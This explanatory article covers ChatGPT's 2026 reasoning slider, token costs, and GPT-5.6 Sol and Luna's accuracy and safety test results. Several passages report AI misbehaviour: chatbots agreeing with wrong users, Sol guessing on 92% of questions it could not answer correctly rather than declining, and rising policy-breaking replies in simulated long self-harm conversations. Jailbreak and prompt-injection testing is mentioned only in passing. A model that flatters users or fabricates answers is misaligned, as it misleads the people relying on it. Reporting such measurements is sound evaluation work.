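The change in models was larger than the addition of the slider, which only slightly changed the menu. In July, a Plus subscriber who moved from Instant to Medium switched from GPT-5.5 Instant to GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer-generation model with a different writing style. From August, both settings used Sol.

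OpenAI hasn't published how much longer the model reasons at each position, but older figures give a rough idea of the spacing. Windows Report's *You can now choose how hard GPT-5 can "think" in ChatGPT* lists internal effort values for an earlier version of the thinking-time control: 5 for Light, 18 for Standard, 64 for Extended and 200 for Heavy. Extended was about 3.6 times as high as Standard, and Heavy about 11 times. These values aren't seconds or tokens. They applied to GPT-5, and OpenAI has since shortened some of the settings. If the spacing is still similar, each step up the slider adds far more reasoning than the step before it.

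ChatGPT Work already had a slider, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT and restricts free users*. Some levels in Work have different names, such as Light, so the settings in the two products don't correspond exactly.

### What a longer answer costs

OpenAI's developer prices show why it limits the higher positions. On 6 August, it charged developers using GPT-5.6 Sol $30 per million output tokens, including reasoning tokens.

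Suppose a model gives a 300-token answer, which is a few short paragraphs. At Instant, with no reasoning, the output costs 300 × $30 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.009, or 0.9 cents. If the model first writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning, it produces 5,300 tokens in total, and the output costs about 16 cents. The user sees an answer of the same length in both cases, but the second costs almost 18 times as much.

The token counts are only examples. A real answer at High might use far fewer or far more reasoning tokens, and the sum excludes what developers pay for the text they send in.

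At list price, a $20 subscription would cover about 2,200 of the short answers a month, or about 126 of the long ones, which is roughly four a day. This gives only a sense of scale, because subscribers don't pay list price and it isn't what the model costs OpenAI to run.

### Does a higher level give a better answer?

A higher level often helps, but the published evidence on GPT-5.6 shows that it isn't always worth the wait. Most of this evidence comes from OpenAI's *The builder's guide to GPT‑5.6* (2026), which collects lessons from companies that build products on the models.

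OpenAI compared two models on Agents' Last Exam, a test for AI agents, using the same surrounding software for both. GPT-5.6 Sol at low reasoning scored higher than GPT-5.5 at high reasoning, so a newer model can make up for less reasoning. The comparison doesn't show how much Sol would gain from a higher setting, because both the model and the reasoning level changed.

Hex, a company that makes data-analysis software, tried Sol in its own product and got its best results at low effort. Its AI research lead said that the model recognised when the data wasn't there, didn't follow bad leads and reached the right answer with fewer tokens. Extra reasoning could plausibly do harm in such cases. If a table doesn't contain last year's sales, a model that keeps working might estimate them from something else, when the best answer is that the figure is missing. But Hex is one company with one kind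 of task, and OpenAI chose the quotation for a guide that promotes the model.

A third result comes from ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a model has to work out the rules of unfamiliar puzzle environments. Sol scored 13.3% with the standard software. OpenAI then let the model keep its earlier reasoning from one step to the next and compress long histories. The score rose to 38.3% with only about a sixth as many output tokens, so the amount of reasoning text is a poor measure of its quality. In the first setup, Sol had presumably spent much of its effort repeating reasoning it had already done.

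These results come from developers' tools and mostly from long agent tasks, not from the August version of Sol in Chat. OpenAI's August announcement compares Sol with GPT-5.5 Instant but gives no scores for each slider position, so Plus subscribers can't look up how much more accurate Sol is at High than at Medium.

The Decoder's *OpenAI staffer maps out which of GPT-5.6 Sol's five reasoning levels* summarises advice from OpenAI employee Vaibhav Srivastav on choosing a level. Low settings suit quick tasks with a clear answer, medium suits planning and analysis, and high settings suit complex work with many steps or careful checking. Srivastav recommends starting low and moving up only when necessary. He advises people coming from GPT-5.5 to start one level lower than they are used to, because the two models' levels don't match.

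The advice predates the Chat slider and covers some levels that the slider doesn't have, such as one that splits a task among several agents. The general approach still works well enough. Someone who used High for everything with GPT-5.5 could try Medium with Sol, then move the slider up and retry if the answer looks superficial or a mistake would have serious consequences.

### How Sol's answers changed

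OpenAI changed how Sol writes as well as how long it thinks. According to OpenAI's announcement, Sol gives more focused answers, matches the amount of detail to the question, avoids unnecessary formatting, and corrects the user when agreeing wouldn't help. OpenAI also reported that Sol makes fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant.

Answer length should depend on the request. A quick question should get a direct answer with the context the user needs. A request for a plan or research should get a fuller response in which the main recommendation is still easy to find.

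OpenAI had tried to fix the same faults before. In its release notes of 28 May, it promised fewer overly long or bullet-heavy responses from GPT-5.5 Instant, and a month later it promised less templated formatting from the same model. It announced a similar improvement in August, which suggests that the earlier updates had only partly worked.

The change to how Sol handles disagreement may matter more than the change to its style. Chatbots tend to go along with what a user says, even when the user is wrong. For example, a user might ask for a budget based on a plan to save on interest by making only the minimum credit card payment each month. An agreeable model would draw up the budget, but a more useful one would first point out that minimum payments increase the total interest because the debt lasts longer.

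OpenAI's announcement includes no example of such a correction and no figure for how often Sol makes one, so it is hard to judge how much changed. A model can also mistakenly correct a user who was right.

The last change was meant to make the settings more consistent, so that a higher one would feel like the same model taking more time, with no change of tone. This is useful in a long conversation, where a subscriber might discuss a holiday at Instant, move to High to compare three routes, and then go back to Instant for small questions. Under the July arrangement, two different models would have written those replies.

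Subscribers who liked the longer style can ask for it. ChatGPT has settings for how concise and how warm its answers are, and since July, Plus and Pro users have been able to save up to 5,000 characters of custom instructions.

### The bike ride to Ocean Beach

OpenAI illustrated the new style with a question about cycling in San Francisco. The user asks whether they can ride from the Mission, an inland district, to Ocean Beach on the Pacific coast after work without getting soaked, then adds that they will leave around 5:30.

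GPT-5.5 Instant's first answer is about 175 words long. It opens with "Probably yes", followed by bullet points on rain, wind and temperature. Another paragraph covers coastal mist, the drawbacks of a cotton shirt, the case for a windbreaker, and an official warning about high surf and rip currents. After the user gives the departure time, the model repeats most of the forecast in about 165 words, with new bullet points and a separate prediction for each half of the route.

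According to Sol's first answer, which is about 70 words long, the rider should stay dry, the headwind will be the bigger problem, and a light wind layer is worth bringing. The answer includes a small weather panel and an offer to watch the forecast and send an alert if rain appears. The second answer, about 50 words long, confirms that no rain is forecast for the evening and repeats the advice about a windbreaker.

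OpenAI considers Sol's answer stronger because it addresses the real question first, identifies wind as the main issue and includes only what the rider needs. The first two reasons largely apply to GPT-5.5 Instant's answer, which also began with a yes and included the point that the rider was more likely to be slowed by wind than to get wet. The main difference is that Sol gave roughly the same advice with less repetition and in about a third of the words, and its second answer was much easier to use.

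Sol's shorter answer left out the surf and rip current warning that GPT-5.5 Instant mentioned. The omission is reasonable because the user asked only about getting wet on the way, but a rider who planned to go into the water would have wanted to know. Any model that gives focused answers has to predict which extra facts matter, and some of those predictions will be wrong.

OpenAI also picked this example itself. It shows what the company was aiming for, and it can't show how often Sol achieves it.

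### Why Work and Codex kept the July version

OpenAI limited the new version of Sol to Chat because it had tuned that version for everyday conversation. It gave no further explanation in its announcement.

Chat users usually want the reply itself, so making it shorter and clearer improves the product. Work and Codex users mainly want a finished presentation or a working program, and the written reply reports what the agent did. If Codex has edited nine files, the developer may want to hear about all nine, but a model trained to drop details that seem unnecessary might mention only the important ones. Companies also build routines around how an agent behaves, and a change of style can break those routines.

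In August, a Plus subscriber who asked the same question in Chat and in Work could get noticeably different answers, even though the model was called GPT-5.6 Sol in both.

OpenAI has continued to treat Chat separately from Work and Codex, and its release notes describe their models as separate. It introduced GPT-6 Sol in Work and Codex on 22 September and put GPT-6 into Chat two weeks later. In November it did much the same with GPT-6.2. Europa Press' *OpenAI lanza una versión de GPT-6.2 Sol optimizada para conversaciones cotidianas* (2026) reported a version of GPT-6.2 Sol for everyday conversations in the Chat tab.

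### Do more controls help?

Reviewers disagreed about the slider. Android Authority called it "seamless", and KNTS liked that subscribers no longer had to pick from a long list of model names. The Decoder doubted that the slider would help people use AI better. It argued that users had largely ignored the old model switcher, and that choosing the right model had probably mattered much more than choosing among five levels of reasoning.

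The Decoder had made a related objection in its earlier article about Srivastav's advice, writing that even ambitious users will struggle to pick the right level without running their own tests. It also noted that OpenAI had once aimed to make ChatGPT so simple that it needed almost no interface.

Sam Altman's figures give some support to the claim that people ignore such controls. Only 7% of Plus subscribers used reasoning models before ChatGPT began choosing models for them, although they were paying for access and could see the option.

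The argument for a manual control is that users have information the model lacks. Two people might ask the same question about a clause in a tenancy agreement, one out of curiosity and the other because they have to sign in an hour. An automatic system receives almost the same words from both, and only the users know how serious a mistake would be. They also know whether they can wait two minutes for an answer, and whether they would rather save a limited allowance for something harder later in the day.

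The August slider was also safer to ignore than the old switcher, because subscribers who never touch it still get Sol. Those who never touched the switcher got GPT-5.5 Instant for most questions and missed the better model. This greatly weakens The Decoder's comparison, because the choice OpenAI removed was more important than the one it left.

The objection became stronger again on 14 September, when OpenAI ended automatic switching for Plus and Pro. A subscriber who leaves the slider at Instant now gets an Instant answer even to a hard question. According to OpenAI's help page in mid-October, asking ChatGPT to "think harder" won't move it to a different thinking level, although many people probably believe that it does.

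For about five weeks, Plus and Pro subscribers had both a manual slider and automatic switching, a combination that would serve people who use the slider and people who don't. Business customers still have a version of it, in a setting that lets ChatGPT add thinking while Instant is selected. Subscribers who use the slider regularly probably lost little when automatic switching ended in September. Those who don't now get less reasoning on hard questions than they did in August, and they are probably the majority, judging by the 7% figure.

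### GPT-6 in Chat

OpenAI began replacing GPT-5.6 Sol as the paid default on 7 October, two months after the retuned version arrived. Plus and Pro subscribers got GPT-6 Sol at every slider position from Instant to Extra High. The Pro position didn't change, because it already used GPT-6 Pro, which runs on GPT-6 Astra, a more capable model. The slider and the levels on each plan stayed the same.

Subscribers who had left the model menu on "Latest" moved to GPT-6 and kept their thinking level, while those who had selected GPT-5.6 Sol stayed on it.

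GPT-6 brought two visible changes to Chat. It can start answering while it is still thinking or using tools, and add to the answer as it finds more, which makes the higher positions less tedious to use. OpenAI also introduced Intelligent UI, which lets answers include diagrams, side-by-side comparisons and working tools such as a calculator or a bill splitter. Neither feature has a separate charge or quota.

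Intelligent UI's visual elements are slightly at odds with the plainer answers that the August update had promised. The two aims are compatible in principle, since OpenAI says that ChatGPT still uses simple text when that works best. But OpenAI also provides a setting that reduces the visual elements without removing all of them, so some subscribers evidently wanted fewer visuals, or OpenAI expected them to.

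Plus subscribers can use GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model available to them, in Work and Codex but not in Chat, the part of ChatGPT that most people open.

Since 9 September, ChatGPT Voice has been able to use GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra for harder questions. Users choose the model and the amount of reasoning with the same slider controls as in text chats.

OpenAI changed the default again in late November. According to IT之家's *OpenAI宣布GPT-6.2 Sol登陆ChatGPT，GPT-5.6系列将于12月23日退役* (2026), published on 24 November, GPT-6.2 Sol came to Chat less than a week after it appeared in Work and Codex. By early December, for accounts that had received the update, "Latest" meant GPT-6.2 at every setting from Instant to Extra High.

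GPT-6.2 has no Pro version. According to OpenAI's December help page, Pro subscribers have to open the list of models and choose "6 Pro", which doesn't appear while GPT-6.2 is selected. Clicking the label above the slider opens that list. Pro is therefore a separate choice of model again for these subscribers, and August's simple five-position slider is partly gone.

The same month, Barlow (2026), in *ChatGPT's GPT-6.2 honeymoon is over*, reported that OpenAI had made a billing mistake when it launched GPT-6.2. With the mistake fixed, OpenAI said, "the same work will use more of your plan's usage allowance", and paying users could reach their limits up to 40% faster. If each task uses 40% more, an allowance that used to cover 100 tasks covers about 71. The wording suggests that this mainly affects Work and Codex, which have their own allowances, and may not affect the thinking limits in Chat.

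GPT-5.6 Sol may soon disappear from ChatGPT altogether. IT之家's headline says OpenAI will retire the GPT-5.6 series on 23 December. OpenAI's December help page doesn't list that date and still says that the GPT-6 rollout doesn't retire older models. But that sentence dates from October and may not account for GPT-6.2. About a month's notice would also match how OpenAI retired GPT-4.5 in June.

If the date is right, subscribers who chose to stay on GPT-5.6 Sol will have to switch models, and OpenAI will need a new fallback for the $200 plan. The version of Sol that OpenAI tuned for Chat will by then have lasted about four and a half months.

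## How much more accurate are Luna and Sol than the model they replaced?

In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol both made considerably fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant. On financial, medical and legal questions, answers with at least one factual error were about 62% less common with Luna and 68% less common with Sol, according to OpenAI's announcement.

The 62% is Luna's best result. On OpenAI's two other sets of questions, Luna reduced errors by roughly 30%, while Sol reduced them by roughly 60% on all three sets. Independent test results are less favorable to both models, but they are for the July versions in OpenAI's API, not the August versions that free users and subscribers got in Chat.

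### How OpenAI counted the errors

OpenAI chose all three sets of questions because models are likely to get them wrong. The table shows how much each model reduced errors compared with GPT-5.5 Instant.

| Question set | What it contains | Luna | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality-heavy | Questions typical of ChatGPT conversations that depend on facts | Roughly 30% | Roughly 60% |
| User-flagged failures | Conversations in which users reported a factual error by an earlier model | Roughly 30% | Roughly 60% |
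| High-stakes | Difficult medical, legal and financial questions | Over 60% | Roughly 60% |

OpenAI calls the factuality-heavy set its primary one, but its announcement used the high-stakes set, where Luna did best.

A separate language model with web access checked the answers for errors. OpenAI then calculated the share of individual claims that were wrong and the share of answers with at least one wrong claim. These rates can differ a lot. According to Aigazine, GPT-5.2 Thinking got 0.8% of claims wrong in an earlier OpenAI test but made an error in 5.8% of its answers. The rates for GPT-5.1 Thinking were 1.5% and 8.8%, so GPT-5.2 Thinking's error rate was 47% lower by claims and 34% lower by answers.

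The 62% and 68% figures are based on whole answers. This is a sensible measure for high-stakes questions, because one wrong deadline can spoil an otherwise correct answer about an eviction notice.

However, counting the share of answers with at least one error also favours short answers. Suppose a model gets 2% of its claims wrong, and the mistakes are independent. An answer with 20 claims has a 33% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.98²⁰), and an answer with 16 claims has a 28% chance. The share of answers with an error would fall by about 17% just because the model wrote less.

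On OpenAI's main health test, Luna's answers were 18% shorter on average than GPT-5.5 Instant's. OpenAI gives no answer lengths for the factuality sets, so it isn't clear how much shorter answers contributed to the drops there. They could hardly explain most of a 62% drop, but they could explain a good part of a 30% drop if that figure also counts answers. OpenAI doesn't specify whether it does.

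The grading model also makes mistakes, which can make an improvement look smaller or larger than it is. Suppose 20% of an old model's answers and 5% of a new model's contain an error, a drop of 75%. If the grader also marks 5% of the correct answers as wrong, the measured rates become 24% and about 10%, a drop of 59%. But a grader that makes the same factual mistakes as the new model would miss some of its errors and make it look more accurate than it is.

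OpenAI doesn't say which reasoning setting it used for the factuality tests. It probably tested quick answers, as it did in its safety tests, because it compared the models with GPT-5.5 Instant.

### Why the 62% doesn't apply to every question

Some reports didn't mention that the figure applies only to certain subjects. The Next Web's *OpenAI removes the daily limit on free ChatGPT chats* summarised the change as "62% fewer factual errors", from which a reader could easily conclude that Luna makes 62% fewer mistakes on every subject.

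Luna, the free model, is close to Sol, the paid model, in accuracy on medical, legal and financial questions, but much further behind on other factual questions. For every 100 faulty answers GPT-5.5 Instant gave on these high-stakes questions, Luna gave 38 and Sol gave 32, so Luna gave about a fifth more than Sol. On each of the other sets of questions, Luna gave about 70 and Sol about 40, so Luna gave about three-quarters more.

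OpenAI doesn't explain why Luna improved so much more on high-stakes questions. It may have focused its training on these subjects, since the May release showed a similar pattern. According to Claimer's *Public evidence library*, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer false claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes questions, and 37.3% fewer on conversations that users had flagged. If it did focus on high-stakes subjects, it put the effort where mistakes do the most harm, but the 62% would be a poor guide to Luna's accuracy on other subjects, such as medieval history.

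The set of user-flagged failures is also slightly biased in favour of new models. If two models each get 10% of questions wrong, but not the same 10%, the second will look much better on the questions the first got wrong, even though the two are equally accurate overall. The effect is weaker here because OpenAI collected complaints about more than one earlier model, and GPT-5.5 Instant wouldn't have made all of those mistakes. Even so, Luna's 30% on this set is probably a little too favourable.

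OpenAI describes Sol's improvements as statistically significant and "more consistent". It calls Luna's improvements substantial but doesn't say they were statistically significant. It also doesn't give the number of questions in each set. A 62% drop is unlikely to be due to chance unless the set was tiny, but the 30% figures are less certain.

It is also unclear which version of GPT-5.5 Instant OpenAI used for comparison, because it updated that model in May and again in June. According to a general note in the August system card, scores for older models come from their latest versions. But the card's health scores for GPT-5.5 Instant are identical to those in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), which came out on 5 May, before either update. If OpenAI also used that early version in the factuality tests, it compared Luna with a model that free users no longer had by August, and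 the real improvement could be larger or smaller than 62%.

### How often are the answers still wrong?

Users can't tell from a relative figure like 62% how often Luna makes mistakes. OpenAI charts the error rates in its system card but gives only relative figures in the card's text and the announcement.

The same 62% can describe very different situations. The starting rates in this table are invented.

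| | If GPT-5.5 Instant was wrong in 30% of answers | If it was wrong in 5% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Luna's rate after a 62% drop | 11.4%, or about 1 in 9 | 1.9%, or about 1 in 53 |
| Faulty answers avoided per 100 questions | About 19 | About 3 |
| Chance of at least one faulty answer in 10 questions to Luna | 70% | 17% |

In the first case, Luna is a big improvement, but a user with a serious medical question should still check every answer. In the second, both models were fairly reliable, and most users wouldn't notice the change.

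Error rates in everyday use are probably lower than in OpenAI's tests, because the company selected difficult questions. It warns that the results don't reflect the average user's experience. The relative improvement may also be different in everyday use. The old and new models will almost certainly all give the correct boiling point of water, for example, so there is no error to reduce on questions like that.

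### Are the health answers better?

A model can avoid errors by saying very little, so it helps to use a test that also rewards helpful content. OpenAI's HealthBench does this for health advice. It consists of 5,000 conversations with grading criteria written by physicians, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. For example, an answer might earn points for telling someone with chest pain to call an ambulance.

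HealthBench Hard uses harder conversations, HealthBench Consensus uses criteria that physicians agreed on, and HealthBench Professional covers questions from clinicians. The scores below are out of 100, and OpenAI adjusted them for answer length.

| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant | Luna | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 51.4 | 53.3 | 55.0 |
| HealthBench Hard | 22.9 | 28.7 | 31.4 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 94.7 | 94.8 | 95.5 |
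| HealthBench Professional | 38.4 | 44.1 | 54.0 |

OpenAI adjusts the scores for length because a longer answer has more chances to meet the criteria, so a model could raise its score by padding. An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its original score. On the main HealthBench test, OpenAI subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters above that length and adds the same amount for every 500 characters below it.

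Luna originally scored 50.7 on HealthBench, and its answers averaged 1,567 characters, 433 below the standard length. The adjustment therefore adds 433 ÷ 500 × 2.99 ≈ 2.6 points, which brings its score to 53.3. GPT-5.5 Instant originally scored 50.9 and its answers averaged 1,922 characters, so its score rises by only 0.5 points, to 51.4.

Before the adjustment, Luna scored 0.2 points lower than the model it replaced. OpenAI's statement that Luna improved on every health test is true only of the adjusted scores. On HealthBench Consensus, both models scored 94.6 before the adjustment.

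The adjustment is reasonable in principle. OpenAI worked out the size of the penalty by running several of its models at different levels of detail. But the adjustment assumes that every model would gain equally from writing more, and longer answers from Luna might not have included anything else useful. The safer conclusion is only that Luna met about as many of the criteria as GPT-5.5 Instant in 18% less text. Most readers would welcome that, though it isn't evidence that Luna has more medical knowledge.

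The results on the harder tests are more convincing. Luna's original score on HealthBench Hard was 24.9, compared with 21.3 for GPT-5.5 Instant. On HealthBench Professional, its original score was 46.8, compared with 40.7. The length adjustment lowered Luna's Professional score because its answers were long, but Luna still scored higher than GPT-5.5 Instant.

Sol gained 15.6 points over GPT-5.5 Instant on HealthBench Professional, while Luna gained only 5.7. The two models were much closer on OpenAI's high-stakes questions, where they had similar error rates. This is probably because that test only penalises wrong claims, while HealthBench Professional also rewards an answer for including what a clinician needs. A small model can avoid many errors by keeping to facts it has learned, but its answers will then lack any needed details it hasn't learned, such as a drug interaction.

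### What do independent tests show?

Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same tests on models from many developers, tested the July versions of GPT-5.6 through the API, so its results don't directly measure what people use in Chat.

Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs GPT-5.6 Luna* shows how much Luna's score on the company's Intelligence Index depends on the thinking level. The index combines nine tests of factual knowledge, science, coding and office work.

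| Thinking level | GPT-5.6 Luna (July) | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 55 |
| Low | 34 | 57 |
| Medium | 39 | 59 |
| High | 47 | 60 |
| Extra high | 50 | 61 |
| Maximum | 52 | 61 |

Luna, a small model, gains 25 points between the lowest and highest reasoning levels, while the much more capable GPT-6 Astra gains only six. People who use the Think button therefore stand to benefit, but Luna at its highest level still scores below Astra with no reasoning.

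OpenAI hasn't said which of these levels Luna uses in Chat, but quick answers probably use little or no reasoning. Luna's best-known score is misleading for most free users because it was measured at maximum reasoning. At that setting, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026) gave Luna 51 points and Sol 59. The company published it at the July launch, after helping OpenAI with pre-release testing.

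At that level, Luna took almost three minutes to start its answer, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 Luna (max) vs. gpt-oss-120b (high)*. The June version of GPT-5.5 Instant took about two seconds, according to the same site's *GPT-5.5 Instant (June 2026)*. That page has no Intelligence Index score for GPT-5.5 Instant, so it doesn't show which of the two models is better.

Scores from different versions of the index aren't comparable either. Luna at maximum reasoning scored 52 on version 4.1.1 and 38 on version 4.3, because Artificial Analysis had changed the tests.

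### Did Luna get worse at hard science questions?

Luna does badly in a closer comparison with GPT-5.5 Instant on individual tests. The figures below come from LLMBase's *GPT-5.6 Luna (Non-reasoning)* and Design for Online's *GPT-5.5 Instant (May 2026)* (2026), which both republish results from Artificial Analysis.

| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant (May) | July Luna, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA, graduate-level science questions | 84.6% | 64.5% |
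| Humanity's Last Exam, very hard academic questions | 20.3% | 6.7% |
| SciCode, scientific programming | 50.3% | 39.9% |

On GPQA, Luna gave more than twice as many wrong answers as the older model. Its score is still respectable, since experts with PhDs get about 65%.

The comparison is unfair to Luna because GPT-5.5 Instant, despite its name, does a little reasoning before it answers, while Luna did none in these tests. Luna would probably close part of the gap at a low thinking level. The August version may also do better than the July one.

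Still, these results give reason to doubt that Luna is better at everything. If Luna answers without reasoning in Chat, free users may now get worse quick answers to difficult science questions than they did in July. That would support The Decoder's warning that smaller models are less reliable, but it wouldn't contradict OpenAI's tests, because giving correct facts about a tax rule and solving a physics problem are different skills. Free users with a hard science or mathematics problem should probably select Think, even if Luna's first answer sounds confident.

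### Does Sol admit when it doesn't know?

Artificial Analysis also has a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. Models use what they learned in training to answer questions on subjects such as law, health, business and software. They gain points for correct answers, lose points for wrong ones, and lose nothing if they decline to answer. Scores run from −100 to 100, and zero means a model gave as many wrong answers as correct ones.

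The July version of Luna scored −10 at maximum reasoning. A model could get that score by, for example, answering 40 out of 100 questions correctly and 50 incorrectly, and declining the other 10. OpenAI's older gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download, scored −49. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has since scored 67 on a harder version of the test that Artificial Analysis introduced in October.

The results for Sol seem to conflict with OpenAI's claims. In July, Artificial Analysis found that Sol at maximum reasoning was slightly more accurate than GPT-5.5 but had a higher hallucination rate. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported hallucination rates of 92% for Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra.

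The hallucination rate covers only the questions that a model fails to answer correctly, and measures how often it gives a wrong answer instead of a partial one or none. Sol's 92% is therefore not the share of all its answers that were wrong. Suppose a model answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly. With a hallucination rate of 92%, it would give wrong answers to about 37 of the remaining 40, compared with about 20 at a rate of 51%.

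Sol can guess too often on Artificial Analysis's test and still make fewer errors than GPT-5.5 Instant in Chat. Artificial Analysis used the highest thinking level and compared the July version of Sol with the full GPT-5.5 rather than GPT-5.5 Instant. The test also measures memory, whereas Sol can search the web in ChatGPT. OpenAI says the August version makes better use of its sources, especially for answers that depend on dates, numbers or rules.

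Sol is therefore probably most reliable when it has a source to work from. For an obscure fact, such as the year a small company was founded, it makes sense to ask ChatGPT to search, and then to open the page it cites.

### Academic tests and the newer Luna

Academic researchers also tend to use the API. *SPRING-5* (2026), for instance, tested Luna at low reasoning and Sol at medium. It measures how efficiently agents use software tools, not factual accuracy. The API doesn't let researchers control how much the models' answers vary from one run to the next, so the paper gives ranges instead of single scores. Small differences between models in other tests may also be due to chance.

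A test of GPT-6 Luna may now be more relevant to free users, because OpenAI planned to move their accounts to that model in October. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a reliability test published in November, gave GPT-6 Luna 63.0% at low reasoning and 74.8% at extra high. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 93.1% and 97.3% at the same levels. Extra reasoning again helped Luna, the smaller model, more than Sol, but Luna's score at extra high was again well below Sol's at low. These are developer settings, and the versions in Chat may behave differently.

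## What did the safety tests find, and does unlimited chatting add risk?

In OpenAI's simulated long conversations about self-harm, about 10% of GPT-5.6 Sol's messages and 9% of GPT-5.6 Luna's broke OpenAI's safety policies, compared with about 3% for GPT-5.5 Instant, the model they replaced. On most other safety tests the new models did about as well as the old one, and most of their scores for users under 18 were higher.

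Unlimited chatting may add some risk for people who rely on ChatGPT heavily or turn to it in a crisis, but the available studies don't measure that effect directly. The added risk may also be smaller than it seems, because the old cap never stopped free users from chatting.

### How OpenAI scores safety

OpenAI's main safety measure, "not_unsafe", is the share of answers that contain nothing the company's policies prohibit. A score of 0.95 means that 95 answers in 100 complied. Other language models grade the answers, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, which introduced some of these tests in October 2025.

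The measure checks only for prohibited content, so an answer to someone in distress could presumably pass without mentioning a helpline or asking whether the person is safe.

The scores also make the model look worse than it would in everyday use. OpenAI built the tests from real conversations that its earlier models had handled badly. It ran them at the lowest thinking level and without ChatGPT's system-level safeguards, such as filters that block an answer after the model has written it.

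Failures in everyday use are much rarer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) estimated them by taking past ChatGPT conversations and having the July version of Sol rewrite the last answer. About 0.02% of Sol's answers (2 in 10,000) broke the mental health policy, compared with 0.03% for GPT-5.5. Prohibited sexual content appeared in about 0.07% of Sol's answers, up from 0.05% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI made these estimates only for the July version of Sol, not for Luna.

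A rate of 0.02% is low for any one user, but it would still mean 200,000 bad answers in every billion.

### Single answers

In one group of tests, OpenAI graded only the model's last answer in each conversation. The table compares the August models with the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant, the last version before the change.

| Category | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | Sol (August) | Luna (August) |
|---|---|---|---|
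| Violent illegal acts | 0.967 | 0.959 | 0.957 |
| Non-violent illegal acts | 0.987 | 0.997 | 0.990 |
| Extremism | 0.943 | 0.906 | 0.925 |
| Hate | 0.965 | 0.982 | 0.965 |
| Self-harm | 0.937 | 0.934 | 0.932 |
| Gore | 0.827 | 0.765 | 0.865 |
| Sexual content | 0.970 | 0.914 | 0.974 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.939 | 0.922 | 0.966 |

Sol scored worse on gore and sexual content, but OpenAI found no statistically significant change in its other scores. The share of its answers with prohibited sexual content rose from 3.0% to 8.6%. OpenAI says an extra safeguard in ChatGPT is meant to keep graphic erotic content from reaching users.

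Gore was the only category where Luna's score went up. The free model therefore held up slightly better than the much larger paid one on single answers. That isn't very surprising, since declining a harmful request takes less knowledge than answering a hard question.

Luna did less well when the request included an image. It scored 0.930 for extremist content in these tests, compared with 0.982 for GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI calls this a minor regression with low statistical significance.

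OpenAI also tested the models against jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety training, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material the model reads from a connected app or website. Both models did about as well as their predecessors, though OpenAI calls its jailbreak results "directional rather than definitive". OpenAI treats both models as High capability in biology and chemistry and in cybersecurity, and keeps its existing GPT-5.6 safeguards in place.

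### Long conversations

In another group of tests, a simulated user keeps pushing the model towards a bad answer over a long conversation. The simulated user reacts to what the model writes, so each conversation develops differently. OpenAI grades every message from the model.

The tests cover self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1* system card, the mental health test covers signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, and the emotional reliance test covers unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT.

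| Subject | GPT-5.5 Instant (original) | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | Sol (August) | Luna (August) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.839 | 0.967 | 0.901 | 0.911 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.965 | 0.989 | 0.961 | 0.965 |
| Mental health | 0.996 | 0.991 | 0.981 | 0.977 |

Based on the self-harm scores, 3.3% of GPT-5.5 Instant's messages broke the policy in June, compared with 9.9% of Sol's and 8.9% of Luna's. The failure rate also rose on the other two subjects, from about 1% to between 2% and 4%.

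Both August models did better on self-harm than the original GPT-5.5 Instant, which failed 16.1% of the time, but they lost about half of the large improvement made by the June update. Free users had the safer June version for only about six weeks. On the other two subjects, neither August model beat the original GPT-5.5 Instant, although Luna matched it on emotional reliance.

The single-answer test for self-harm showed almost no change, with failure rates of 6.3% for GPT-5.5 Instant, 6.6% for Sol and 6.8% for Luna. This test and the long-conversation test use different cases, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Even so, the drop appeared only in the test with long conversations, which are easier to have on a free account without a message cap.

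These percentages are per message, so the share of conversations with at least one failure would be higher. If the model sends ten messages in a conversation and failures are independent, 29% of conversations would contain at least one failure at GPT-5.5 Instant's rate (1 − 0.967¹⁰), and 61% would at Luna's. Failures probably cluster, because a conversation that has gone wrong once tends to stay wrong, so the true shares, which OpenAI doesn't publish, are likely to be lower.

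### Did the problem appear in real use?

OpenAI acknowledges that Sol's drop on self-harm is statistically significant. It doesn't say whether Luna's is, but Luna's failure rate was almost as high, so its drop may well be significant too.

However, OpenAI also tried the change with real users before release and saw no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. It says it will keep monitoring and investigate why the two results differ. It gives no figures for the live test and doesn't say whether the test included Luna.

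Both results could be correct. Real users rarely push a model as persistently as the simulated ones, and ChatGPT's other safeguards were presumably running in the live test.

A live test can also miss a change in something rare. If the rate of bad answers rose from 3 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000, a trial with 10,000 answers in each group would produce about three bad answers in one group and six in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. OpenAI has enough traffic to run a far larger trial, but it is hard to say how much the result rules out without knowing how large the actual trial was.

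The live test also ran before free chats became unlimited, so it probably can't show what happens when people chat for longer. It is good evidence that the average conversation didn't become less safe, but much weaker evidence about a long conversation with someone in crisis.

### The first published tests for users under 18

OpenAI's August system card was its first to include separate tests for users under 18. These tests use stricter standards than the adult tests in some areas, such as eating disorders and access to age-restricted goods.

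| Category | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | Sol (August) | Luna (August) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age-restricted goods and dangerous activities | 0.725 | 0.865 | 0.857 |
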